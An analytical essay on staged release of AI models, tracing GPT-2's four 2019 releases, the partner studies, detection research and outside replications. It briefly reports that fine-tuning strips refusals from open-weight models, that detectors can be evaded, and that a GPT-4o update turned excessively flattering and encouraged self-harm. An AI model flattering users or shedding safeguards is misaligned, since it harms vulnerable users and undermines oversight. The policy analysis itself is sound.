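# Staged release of AI models and what independent implementations do to it

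## What staged release is and what counts as an independent implementation

Staged release means making an AI system available in planned steps, with time between them to study how people use it and to prepare for its misuse. An early example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Staged release depends on nobody else supplying the same thing while the developer waits. If another group builds a similar system, or somebody leaks the original, people no longer have to wait for the developer to release it.

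A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change it without asking the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests to the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can then watch what users do, limit it, or cut them off.

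*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes staged release as a gradual opening over a period fixed in advance. It differs from other release strategies because the developer plans to open the model further. Google fully withheld its image generator Imagen, announcing it but keeping every part in-house, while the volunteer researchers of the BigScience project published all of their language model BLOOM at once. Permanent API access, in which the model never leaves its developer's servers, is harder to distinguish from staged release. During the hosted stage of a staged release, the two differ only in the developer's intention, which can change.

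### What a developer can stage

The simplest way to stage a release is by model size. Developers often train one design in several sizes, measured in parameters (roughly, the model's weights), and the larger versions tend to perform better. OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and ended with one of 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explained that findings from the smaller models were to guide decisions about the larger ones. This works only to the extent that small models resemble large ones. Solaiman later cited research on radicalisation which found that GPT-3 had significantly more potential to generate extremist text than its predecessor, GPT-2.

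A developer can also stage a release by giving some groups of users access before others. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built GROVER, a model that writes news articles, and gave other researchers early access as part of an incremental release. Limiting access to people the developer has vetted is usually called restricted access.

A developer can also stage a release by changing the form of access. OpenAI first let people use its image generator DALL·E 2 on a hosted page and moved to an API seven months later. A software specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) outlined a longer sequence that starts with research papers and the general architecture, moves to an API or a test page, and ends with the weights.

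The last thing is permitted capability, where everyone gets the same system but some of its functions stay restricted. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of Google's image-analysis service, whose face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities and only for customers Google had approved. Such a restriction becomes a stage once the developer plans to lift it.

### What the time between stages is for

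OpenAI gave several reasons for its pauses in 2019. It wanted to look for misuse of the smaller models before deciding on the larger ones, and to give outside researchers time to work on defences, such as software that detects machine-written text. It also hoped people would become a little less trusting of what they read. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

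A developer that grants early access can also withdraw it, so an auditor may hesitate to publish negative findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose the early users.

The remaining purpose is to keep the option of stopping, which depends almost entirely on the form of access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because every existing copy would still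 work even if the company took down its own page.

People can also alter those copies. A content filter that ships with a downloadable model is trivial to switch off, and fine-tuning (a short further round of training on new examples) can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. They argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort, so a developer can at most make the job tedious.

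Shevlane attributes the difficulty to a model being both information and a tool. An API lets people use the tool without receiving the information, whereas a developer who publishes the weights can neither take them back nor control who passes them on. Releasing only part of a model also works badly. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive replies, published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that users had the whole chatbot if they found a substitute for that code online, and otherwise couldn't use it at all.

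"Keeping the option to stop" can mean being able to withdraw what has already been released, or only being able to hold back the next stage. Meta withdrew the public demo of its science model Galactica within three days, after critics had named risks such as disinformation. OpenAI could not have withdrawn any size of GPT-2 this way, because it published the weights at each stage. It could only decline to release the next one. Casper and colleagues recommend partial access before an open release so that a developer can discover unexpected uses while the plan can still change.

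### Solaiman's scale of release options

Solaiman's scale has six options for releasing a model, though people often talk as if a model were either open or closed. She drew it up from systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct access; sometimes not even the knowledge that the system exists | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
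| Gradual or staged | A growing share of the system over a planned period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page on which to enter requests and see results | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, while other parts such as the training data may stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM |

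Further down the table, developers have less control over misuse and outsiders are better able to inspect the system. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the phrase "open source" usually covers the last two rows without distinguishing them. Release becomes irreversible at the first of those two rows, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its line between models a developer can still withdraw and models it cannot in the same place.

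Staged release, in the second row, is a way of moving between the positions described in the other five. Solaiman partly concedes this when she lists GPT-2 as "staged" for its original release but notes that it might now count as downloadable. She also treats vetting as a separate choice, which a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. She trusts vetting least for downloadable systems, because researchers share files with colleagues without the developer seeing it.

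The scale remains in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from it but criticizes it for covering only a developer's decisions about its own interface. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a delay achieves, because whichever row a developer chooses for its own model, the choice doesn't restrict how others release theirs.

### How a comparable system appears elsewhere

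An independent implementation is a comparable system that somebody builds outside the original developer's control. One route is replication, in which a second group deliberately follows the first group's published method. Withholding the weights does not prevent this. A technical paper, the training code and the training settings all make replication easier, and Solaiman lists them separately from the model for that reason. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Rethink Priorities on GPT-3 and its rivals, counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture, is trained from scratch, and scores within two percent of the original on the same tests. A rebuilt model that falls short of this standard might still be good enough for writing spam.

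Separate development means that a group builds a similar system while pursuing its own design, though seldom wholly separately. Rethink Priorities found that most of the early models in GPT-3's class came from small changes to known methods, and that truly simultaneous discovery played little part. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken another six months (plausibly one to eighteen) for anyone else to discover either a model of GPT-3's ability or the regularities behind it.

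In a leak, somebody passes on or publishes the weights without permission, as happened to the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its hosted release began. A leak produces a copy, so it is not an independent implementation, but it still ends the delay. Sharing the weights with more outside partners during a staged release can uncover more problems but also raises the risk of a leak, a trade-off that OpenAI's staff acknowledged in the GPT-2 report.

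Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. Developers distill their own models to get versions that are cheaper to run. Outsiders can attempt it too, because it requires the original model's outputs, which an API supplies, rather than its weights. The resulting model has its own weights, but its abilities come from the original, so it is somewhere between a copy and an independent implementation.

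The protected period of a staged release runs from the decision to withhold a system until the people the developer wanted to keep waiting can get a comparable one. This can be much longer than the time a rival needs to build one, as GPT-3 shows. OpenAI published its description of the model in May 2020 but withheld the weights. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but kept it fully closed. Outsiders could not obtain the weights of an equally good model until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication by Rethink Priorities' count, and even then researchers had to apply for them. The related term lag describes the field as a whole. It is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level.

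### How close is comparable?

Two systems can be equally good at one task and far apart at another. GROVER wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2 may have been easier to misuse in other ways because its training data was more varied. The GPT-2 report said it was unclear how to compare two such models for misuse, especially once people begin fine-tuning them. Models are easier to compare on a narrower question. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological misuse would require. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, so the two were comparable on that test, but the result does not show how they compare at other tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

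Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between whether a system is available and whether people can use it, which depends partly on cost. Running the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting hardware is often easier than buying it, and distillation can reduce the cost much further. A small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, ran on a personal computer, although it could not do everything the full model could.

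The skill needed to run a model can limit access more than the price does. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that generating 150 million English words would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API for GPT-3 and $240 with a privately run copy of BLOOM. But the API required almost no expertise, while running BLOOM required an outstanding computer science graduate who could spend three months on it. BLOOM was therefore a better deal for a competent team, but a lone amateur could hardly use it.

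A protected period can end for some people while it continues for others. The GPT-2 report sorted potential misusers into amateurs with few resources, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. It predicted that staged release would mainly affect the first two. A state agency may be able to rebuild a model from the published paper, whereas an amateur has to wait until somebody puts a downloadable version behind a simple web page.

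The same comparison underlies marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds very little marginal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, but most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline. A comparison on the day of release is also not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and better reasoning makes a model more useful to anyone who has got past them.

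## GPT-2: four releases in nine months and what was learned between them

In 2018 OpenAI's staff tested a new text generator internally, and some of its output alarmed them. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews with AI researchers, some of them at OpenAI. A senior employee told Shevlane that colleagues had talked about "deep fakes for text", and that people had urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections in November. That winter the employee used the model to generate fake news about Brexit. He posted the samples for his colleagues and told them which ones the model had produced on the first attempt, and the worry spread.

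OpenAI's staff held the model back partly because they feared misuse and partly to set an example. They expected AI research to keep speeding up, and thought that researchers who had never practised withholding anything would be unable to do it once it mattered. They were also in a hurry, because if Google published a similar model first, OpenAI would have nothing left to delay. In January 2019 a team at Google had described a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed writing realistic, long articles among the uses they found exciting.

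These motives call for different tests. A delay meant to prevent misuse achieves nothing if nobody would have misused the model, or if those who wanted to could get a similar one elsewhere. A delay meant as a rehearsal can be useful even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### February: the smallest model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, the model continued in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI had also fine-tuned a version on Amazon reviews, so that a user could generate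 a review by choosing a star rating and type of product.

The review generator was a small demonstration of what worried the company. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing as likely misuses. It therefore published only the smallest of four models. The table shows what it released at each step. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later revised the figures.)

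| Month in 2019 | Model released | Published with it | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text | The three larger models, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of text written by all four sizes, part of the training data, and a first analysis of how to detect such text | The two larger models, except for selected partners |
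| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing unreleased models | The largest model, except for partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program that detects GPT-2's text and a document on the model's biases | None of the four models |

In February, OpenAI did not yet have a plan for staged release. It called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was unsure whether the decision was right, and promised only to discuss it again in six months. In May it used the term "staged release" but still gave no dates for the larger models. Solaiman defines a staged release as a gradual opening over a period fixed in advance, and GPT-2's release never quite met that definition.

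OpenAI also conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It had little else to rely on, since the smallest model came with a common open-source licence and an added line asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and label the text it generated. Shevlane doubts that the line created any legal duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

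### May: the 355-million-parameter model

OpenAI gave fuller reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter model next. It judged the model riskier than the smallest one but substantially less risky than the largest, and believed many others could already train something as capable. It also considered how easily different kinds of users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish, what uses people had already found, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI admitted it was still uncertain about some of these.

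Little of this came from watching the smallest model. In April a member of OpenAI's policy team told the senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed that the company did not have nearly enough research to make good decisions. The most concrete reason for the May release was what other groups could already build, and OpenAI could have given that reason without releasing anything first. The first interval did produce the arrangements for studying the model, and these took effect in May.

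### August: the 774-million-parameter model

When OpenAI released the third model on 20 August, two of the three findings it announced were reasons to wait. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers believed GPT-2's news stories almost as often as real ones. Machine-written text was also hard to detect. OpenAI estimated that a website would need a detector with at least 99.9% accuracy to filter it out, but the accuracy of available methods was in the low to mid 90s. OpenAI wrote that the evidence on readers made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. It did not explain in the announcement why it was releasing a larger one anyway.

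OpenAI also found that nobody had yet published a model as large as the biggest GPT-2, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated its work. Some laboratories had deliberately copied the staged approach. OpenAI now expected to release the last model within a few months, unless a partner's research or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind. This was its clearest statement of what would stop the process.

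### November: the full model

Neither happened, and in November OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter model. By then other groups had released larger language models, so withholding this one protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. It also hoped that access to the full model would help people detect its output.

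OpenAI published five findings with the largest GPT-2 model, on credibility, extremist use, detection, observed misuse and bias. It explicitly gave only the first as a reason to release the model. Readers found its text barely more credible than text from the version already available, so the additional risk seemed low.

By the time of the November decision, the last stage of the delay offered little protection. It was still useful as a rehearsal, because abandoning the schedule halfway would have taught others less about how such a schedule works.

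### Who could study the withheld models

The intervals between releases were useful only to people who had something to study. OpenAI began sharing the two larger models with outside partners in May and had named four of them by August. Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model on a particular kind of text, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another.

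OpenAI had to approve each project. Its agreement with the partners ruled out commercial use, and Shevlane reports that they could not share the model or use it for anything but the approved project. Some partners received the model itself, while others could only request text from it through a secure interface. OpenAI deliberately included social scientists among the partners. Another member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with detecting generated text, but none of them had any idea how somebody might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa.

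Each topic had only one group, so no partner could check another's results. The programme also contributed less to the final decision than the list of institutions might suggest. Of the partners' work, only Cornell's and Middlebury's appears among the findings OpenAI published in November. The detection and bias studies cited there were OpenAI's own.

Everyone else had the output dataset. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each of the four model sizes under each of two settings, or about two million in all. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In one setting the program drew from all of these words, and in the other it drew only from the most probable few, a method called top-k truncation. Truncation makes the text more sensible but also easier to detect, because human writers sometimes use unlikely words, which truncation rules out.

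The dataset let anyone study the largest model's writing six months before they could download the model. This was a good way to help defenders without giving attackers a new tool, but the samples came only from the model as OpenAI built it. Nobody could use them to find out what the model would write after fine-tuning on propaganda or fake reviews, because fine-tuning requires the weights.

### How convincing readers found the text

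Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news stories written by GPT-2 and articles from the *New York Times* were credible. Someone had generated many GPT-2 stories and periodically picked some to show, as a disinformation operation might. According to the GPT-2 report, readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, similar to the real articles. In August, OpenAI had cited one group of readers in which 72% believed GPT-2's stories and 83% believed the newspaper's.

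About one reader in six in that group, then, did not believe the *New York Times*. Credibility ratings partly measure how much people trust the news in general, so a score close to the newspaper's is less impressive than it sounds. Kreps and McCain also measured belief in a single article at a single moment, not whether such articles would change anyone's opinions or votes. They surveyed readers in 2019, when most people had probably never knowingly read machine-written text.

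The human filter was a more serious limitation for OpenAI, which was worried about scale, because an operation saves much less labour if a person has to read and choose every story. For the follow-up, Kreps and McCain automated the process. Readers rated the 355-million model 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI described the full model's lead over the middle size as marginal and its lead over the smaller one as significant.

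These scores support the November decision quite well, but the August one less so. Credibility rose by 0.65 points between the 355 and 774 million parameter models, and by only 0.19 between the latter and the full model. By this measure, OpenAI took the larger risk in August, before it had cited any of these scores, and was later reassured that the remaining step was small. A developer that wants to learn from its smaller models has to measure each step before taking it, and the partners' results mostly arrived too late for that.

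### Extremist text

Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Detectors did poorly on this text, although OpenAI reported that an expert could still reasonably suspect from the detectors' results that someone was using a generator.

The experiment is good evidence of what a model can be made to do once its weights are released. In February OpenAI could only guess that fine-tuning would give misusers more control, and its example was its own review generator. By November outside experts had shown this with extremist propaganda. They did not test whether the propaganda would recruit or persuade anyone, and OpenAI knew of no extremist group that had tried.

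It's also unclear what the finding was supposed to change, because three of the four model sizes were already permanently public and the fourth was barely more convincing than the third.

### Detecting the text

OpenAI hoped the time between releases would produce defences, above all a way to detect machine-written text. The usual method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell machine-written text from human-written text. Simple classifiers were right about 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2, but only about 74% of the time on text from the largest. OpenAI then built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the largest GPT-2's text from the web pages used to train GPT-2, and reported a detection rate of about 95%.

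The research produced a better detector within nine months, but OpenAI thought it too weak to use alone. On a website with a million human-written posts a day, a detector that misclassified 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 posts a day as machine-written. At an error rate of 0.01%, which corresponds to the top of the range OpenAI gave in August, it would flag 100. OpenAI recommended combining the detector with human judgement, information about where a text came from, and public education.

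The figures also come from tests in which no one was trying to evade detection. Fine-tuning the model lowered the detectors' accuracy, and a misuser can also change how the program picks words, or generate many texts and post only those that get past the detector. Having a copy of the detector makes this last method easier, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own would help anyone who downloaded it evade detection.

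OpenAI found that larger models' text was harder to classify, but that training on it made detectors more accurate and more robust. When releases are staged by size, defenders who practise on the small model are therefore working on an easier problem, and have to start learning again when the large one is released. The output dataset was more useful to them than the smaller models because it contained the harder text from May onwards. Releasing it was perhaps the best idea of the episode, and didn't depend on releasing any weights.

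### Looking for misuse

OpenAI's staff also monitored public forums. They found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, which depend on sending large volumes of messages for a small return. They found no code or instructions for using it this way, and no case of anyone doing so. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated people could build such a model without its help.

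That second admission severely limits the finding. People who post their plans on a public forum mostly lack the means to carry them out, and a state agency preparing a disinformation campaign does not announce it there. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, thought a foreign power was the most likely misuser. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models. If he was right, OpenAI's monitoring missed the most likely misuser, which it had no obvious way to observe.

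There was also no comparison case in which the same model was released all at once under the same conditions, so the lack of visible misuse has several possible explanations. The delay may have kept the model from people who would have abused it. Few people may have wanted it for that purpose, because hired writers were cheap or the text was still too unreliable. Or the abuse may have happened without anyone noticing. OpenAI would have seen much the same thing on the forums in each case.

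I would not call the evidence worthless, though.

From August anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model, whose stories readers found almost as credible as the full model's, and OpenAI saw no misuse of it in the following weeks either. The absence of the full model can hardly explain the lack of observed misuse in those weeks. This suggests low demand, at least among the people OpenAI could observe, although less than three months is a short time to build a spam business.

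### The critics of 2019

Academic researchers who work on language were mostly hostile to the decision. According to Howard, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to make people think otherwise. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the main response visible in the news and on Twitter was to call the decision a publicity stunt, but cautions that both favour angry reactions. A commentary in Zeus News named Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht among the researchers who mocked the company, and Anima Anandkumar as a more earnest critic.

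According to Shevlane, OpenAI could hardly have avoided the charge. To justify delaying a release, a laboratory has to argue that its model can do something new and powerful, and AI researchers claim credit by making the same argument. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much credit. Some also complained that journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before other scientists could.

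The interviews support part of the suspicion. The senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, and that OpenAI had wanted to frame the public discussion before Google did. But he also said that the staff had expected a miserable reception, which a company seeking publicity would not usually want. That is weak evidence, because he said it afterwards and had an interest in saying it.

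Test scores make the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special easier to check. One researcher joked on Twitter that the model had become dangerous by improving on the previous record by 0.8 points. He was referring to a test on Wikipedia articles, where GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.48 and the previous best model 18.3. Perplexity is roughly a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower scores are better. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, responded with results from another test, LAMBADA, in which a model must use a long passage to predict a word. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on that test, against a previous best of 99, while humans score 1 or 2.

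OpenAI had mainly enlarged an earlier model, as the critics said, but this matters less to the question of release than they supposed, because a generator doesn't have to be original to be useful to a spammer. Howard made the related point that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that it can work at all. OpenAI had already shown that in February, and delaying the release of the weights couldn't undo it.

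The fullest case for publishing everything was *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient by Hugh Zhang, one of its editors. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, but that a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. In his account, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because the public trusted photographs, whereas Photoshop has done little harm because everyone has heard of it.

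Zhang also thought that nobody could put OpenAI's samples directly to malicious use. In the best-known one, GPT-2 described a herd of unicorns with four horns each. He later corrected a related point, because he had linked to the wrong page of samples and the unselected ones were much closer in quality to the ones OpenAI had picked. The correction weakened his argument about quality but not his argument about awareness.

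Zelikman rejected the comparison with Photoshop. He argued that people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so distrust of all written text would harm them far more than distrust of pictures. Misuse also didn't require a coherent page, since someone could fake public support for a cause with thousands of short, varied comments. Fake comments in the American dispute over net neutrality had been recognizable because they followed almost the same template, and a language model would remove that clue. He expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear online within months anyway, but thought lawmakers could use the time before then.

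Zhang's argument about awareness supports announcing GPT-2 at least as strongly as releasing it, since people can learn that a machine writes plausible news without downloading it. He anticipated this objection, replying that few people read a company's research blog, while things built on open models reach a wide public. Releasing the smaller GPT-2 models partly addressed his point, because after the May release a developer named Adam King put up a web page, TalkToTransformer, where anyone could try them.

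He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date. That commitment would have eased some of the suspicion about OpenAI's motives and let defenders know how long they had. OpenAI would also have given up the option of stopping, which it kept until the end and never used.

### Unequal access

Howard had a different worry, that the delay would hold up small organisations that might have worked on defences. He estimated that renting enough hardware to train the full model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying the machines would cost about $20,000, but training would then take ten months. A government that wanted to influence an election could easily pay these sums, but many of the small organisations could not.

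Howard thought a rebuild would take a couple of months or more, and he still saw a benefit in that delay. In computer security, anyone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to adopt a lower standard. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. An early release would lead to misuse sooner, but withholding the model would leave the people affected with fewer defences and less understanding.

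OpenAI's answer was the partner programme and a template agreement, which it published so that other laboratories could share models in the same way. Zelikman quotes a comment by Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, who admitted that it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built wonderful things with GPT-2. He still thought the company had acted responsibly.

This was little help to researchers outside the programme, who had the same access as anyone with an internet connection. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on GROVER, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration page for the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any control over how the program picked words. The group wanted to study how an adversary, who would not accept those limits, might use such a generator, so they built their own.

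Several researchers Shevlane interviewed believed that open access was the best way to find out what a model can do. A doctoral student at Berkeley argued that the field learns this by probing a model together, but he recognised that if the probing shows that people can misuse the model, those people already have it. Another researcher doubted that wide access would produce defences at all, and remarked that sharing early nuclear technology with everyone would not have produced good defences against nuclear weapons.

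Shevlane shares some of these doubts, but he thinks OpenAI weakened its own scheme by giving outsiders so little to do. Far more people outside the company than inside it were capable of studying GPT-2, and some of those it turned away had the skill to make a substitute. Two graduate students at Brown University had wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it from OpenAI, and they put their own version online in August. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a model similar to the largest GPT-2 out of malicious hands for about four to seven months.

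## How outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 before its last stage

Neither of the two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had worked on language models before. In August 2019 they published a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size OpenAI was still withholding. A student in Munich had trained one of the same size by June, but it worked badly and he didn't release it.

### What a rebuild needed

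Rebuilding GPT-2 required its architecture, a large amount of text, training code, computing power, and the skill to make them work together.

GPT-2's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that predicts the next word of a text, was public from February. OpenAI had released code for running the smallest model, and that code had to specify the architecture. The larger models used the same design with more parameters. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of its previous model, GPT, so rebuilders did not have to guess at any undisclosed invention. OpenAI also published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads.

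OpenAI described its training text but did not publish it. It had collected web pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points from other users as a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. It disclosed less about how it cleaned the text. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of a later, similar dataset, OpenAI removed duplicate web addresses and Wikipedia pages, then applied a "heuristic based cleaning" that it did not explain.

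OpenAI withheld the training code, along with some of the settings that determine whether a long training run succeeds. The computing power would normally have cost money, but the Munich student and the Brown group both trained on chips that Google lent them free of charge through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme for researchers.

### The model that fell short

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he worked on it for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the Google team, and to his surprise they usually gave him what he asked for. The final training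 took about a week on a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

Leahy had to guess at details that OpenAI's paper left out. He did not know exactly how OpenAI had varied the size of the weight adjustments during training, or how it had joined separate documents into one stream of text. He was also unsure how it had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training so that it does not depend on any one of them. He also used a different procedure for adjusting the weights, because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had available.

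A week later he conceded that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. The evidence was its perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of an existing text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gives each correct token the probability p after reading everything before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it picked at random from 20 tokens each time. The table compares the scores from Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) with the records from before GPT-2.

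| Test (lower is better) | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 39.14 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (a word that depends on a long passage) | 99 | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 46.54 | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model scored below the records that GPT-2 had broken on all three tests. OpenAI's staff helped him find out how far behind GPT-2 it was. He thought it probably wrote less dangerous text than even the smallest GPT-2, which anybody could already download. He also admitted to what he called rookie mistakes. He had let training text and test text mix, which makes a model look better than it is, and had published samples from a version only about halfway through training.

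Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper as closely as he could. He blamed the gap on differences in his training setup, so OpenAI's withholding of its training code made some difference. It is less clear how long this would have delayed him, because he believed he had already found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

Leahy had already published his code, instructions for building the dataset, and a smaller model. That model was slightly larger than the version OpenAI had released in May, which he noted technically made it the largest GPT-2 model available to the public.

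### The model from Brown

Gokaslan and Cohen avoided much of this guesswork by borrowing working training code from GROVER, a news-writing model that the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had built. *OpenGPT-2* explains that GROVER's developers had trained on a similarly large body of text, so most of their code and settings carried over. The students mainly had to change the model's training task to match GPT-2's, which was predicting the next token.

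GROVER's developers also used staged release and had withheld their larger models in May. But their code alone supplied one of the things OpenAI had withheld, and OpenAI had no say in that.

The students assembled the text in several steps:

1. They took an existing archive of Reddit posts and extracted the links from posts with more than three up-votes, starting from web-scraping code that somebody else had already published.
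2. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also dropped Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests draw on it and a model that had already read the answers would score too well.
3. They extracted the text from each page and kept only what a language-recognition program identified as English.
4. They removed near-duplicates. A program broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and discarded documents whose similarity to another exceeded 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. Comparing eight million documents pair by pair would take about 32 trillion comparisons, so they used a hashing method that groups likely matches first.
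5. They discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the dataset, 8,013,769 documents remained, or about 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI had reported eight million pages and 40 gigabytes. The amounts match closely, but Gokaslan and colleagues could not determine whether their filters resembled OpenAI's. They tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about details of the model and its evaluation, without success.

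OpenAI later accidentally revealed something about how it had cleaned its training text. It published a sample of the text to help people build detectors, and the students saw that every document in the sample was between 40 and 1,024 tokens long. They had already finished their own dataset, but a later rebuilder could have used the clue.

They valued the computing power for training the model at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate for a month's rented hardware. Slower or less convenient machines would have cost considerably less. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20 by June 2024, though he did not specify which of the four sizes he meant.

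### How good was the copy?

Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. This result was much better than Leahy's and is good evidence that the students had trained a model of roughly GPT-2's quality.

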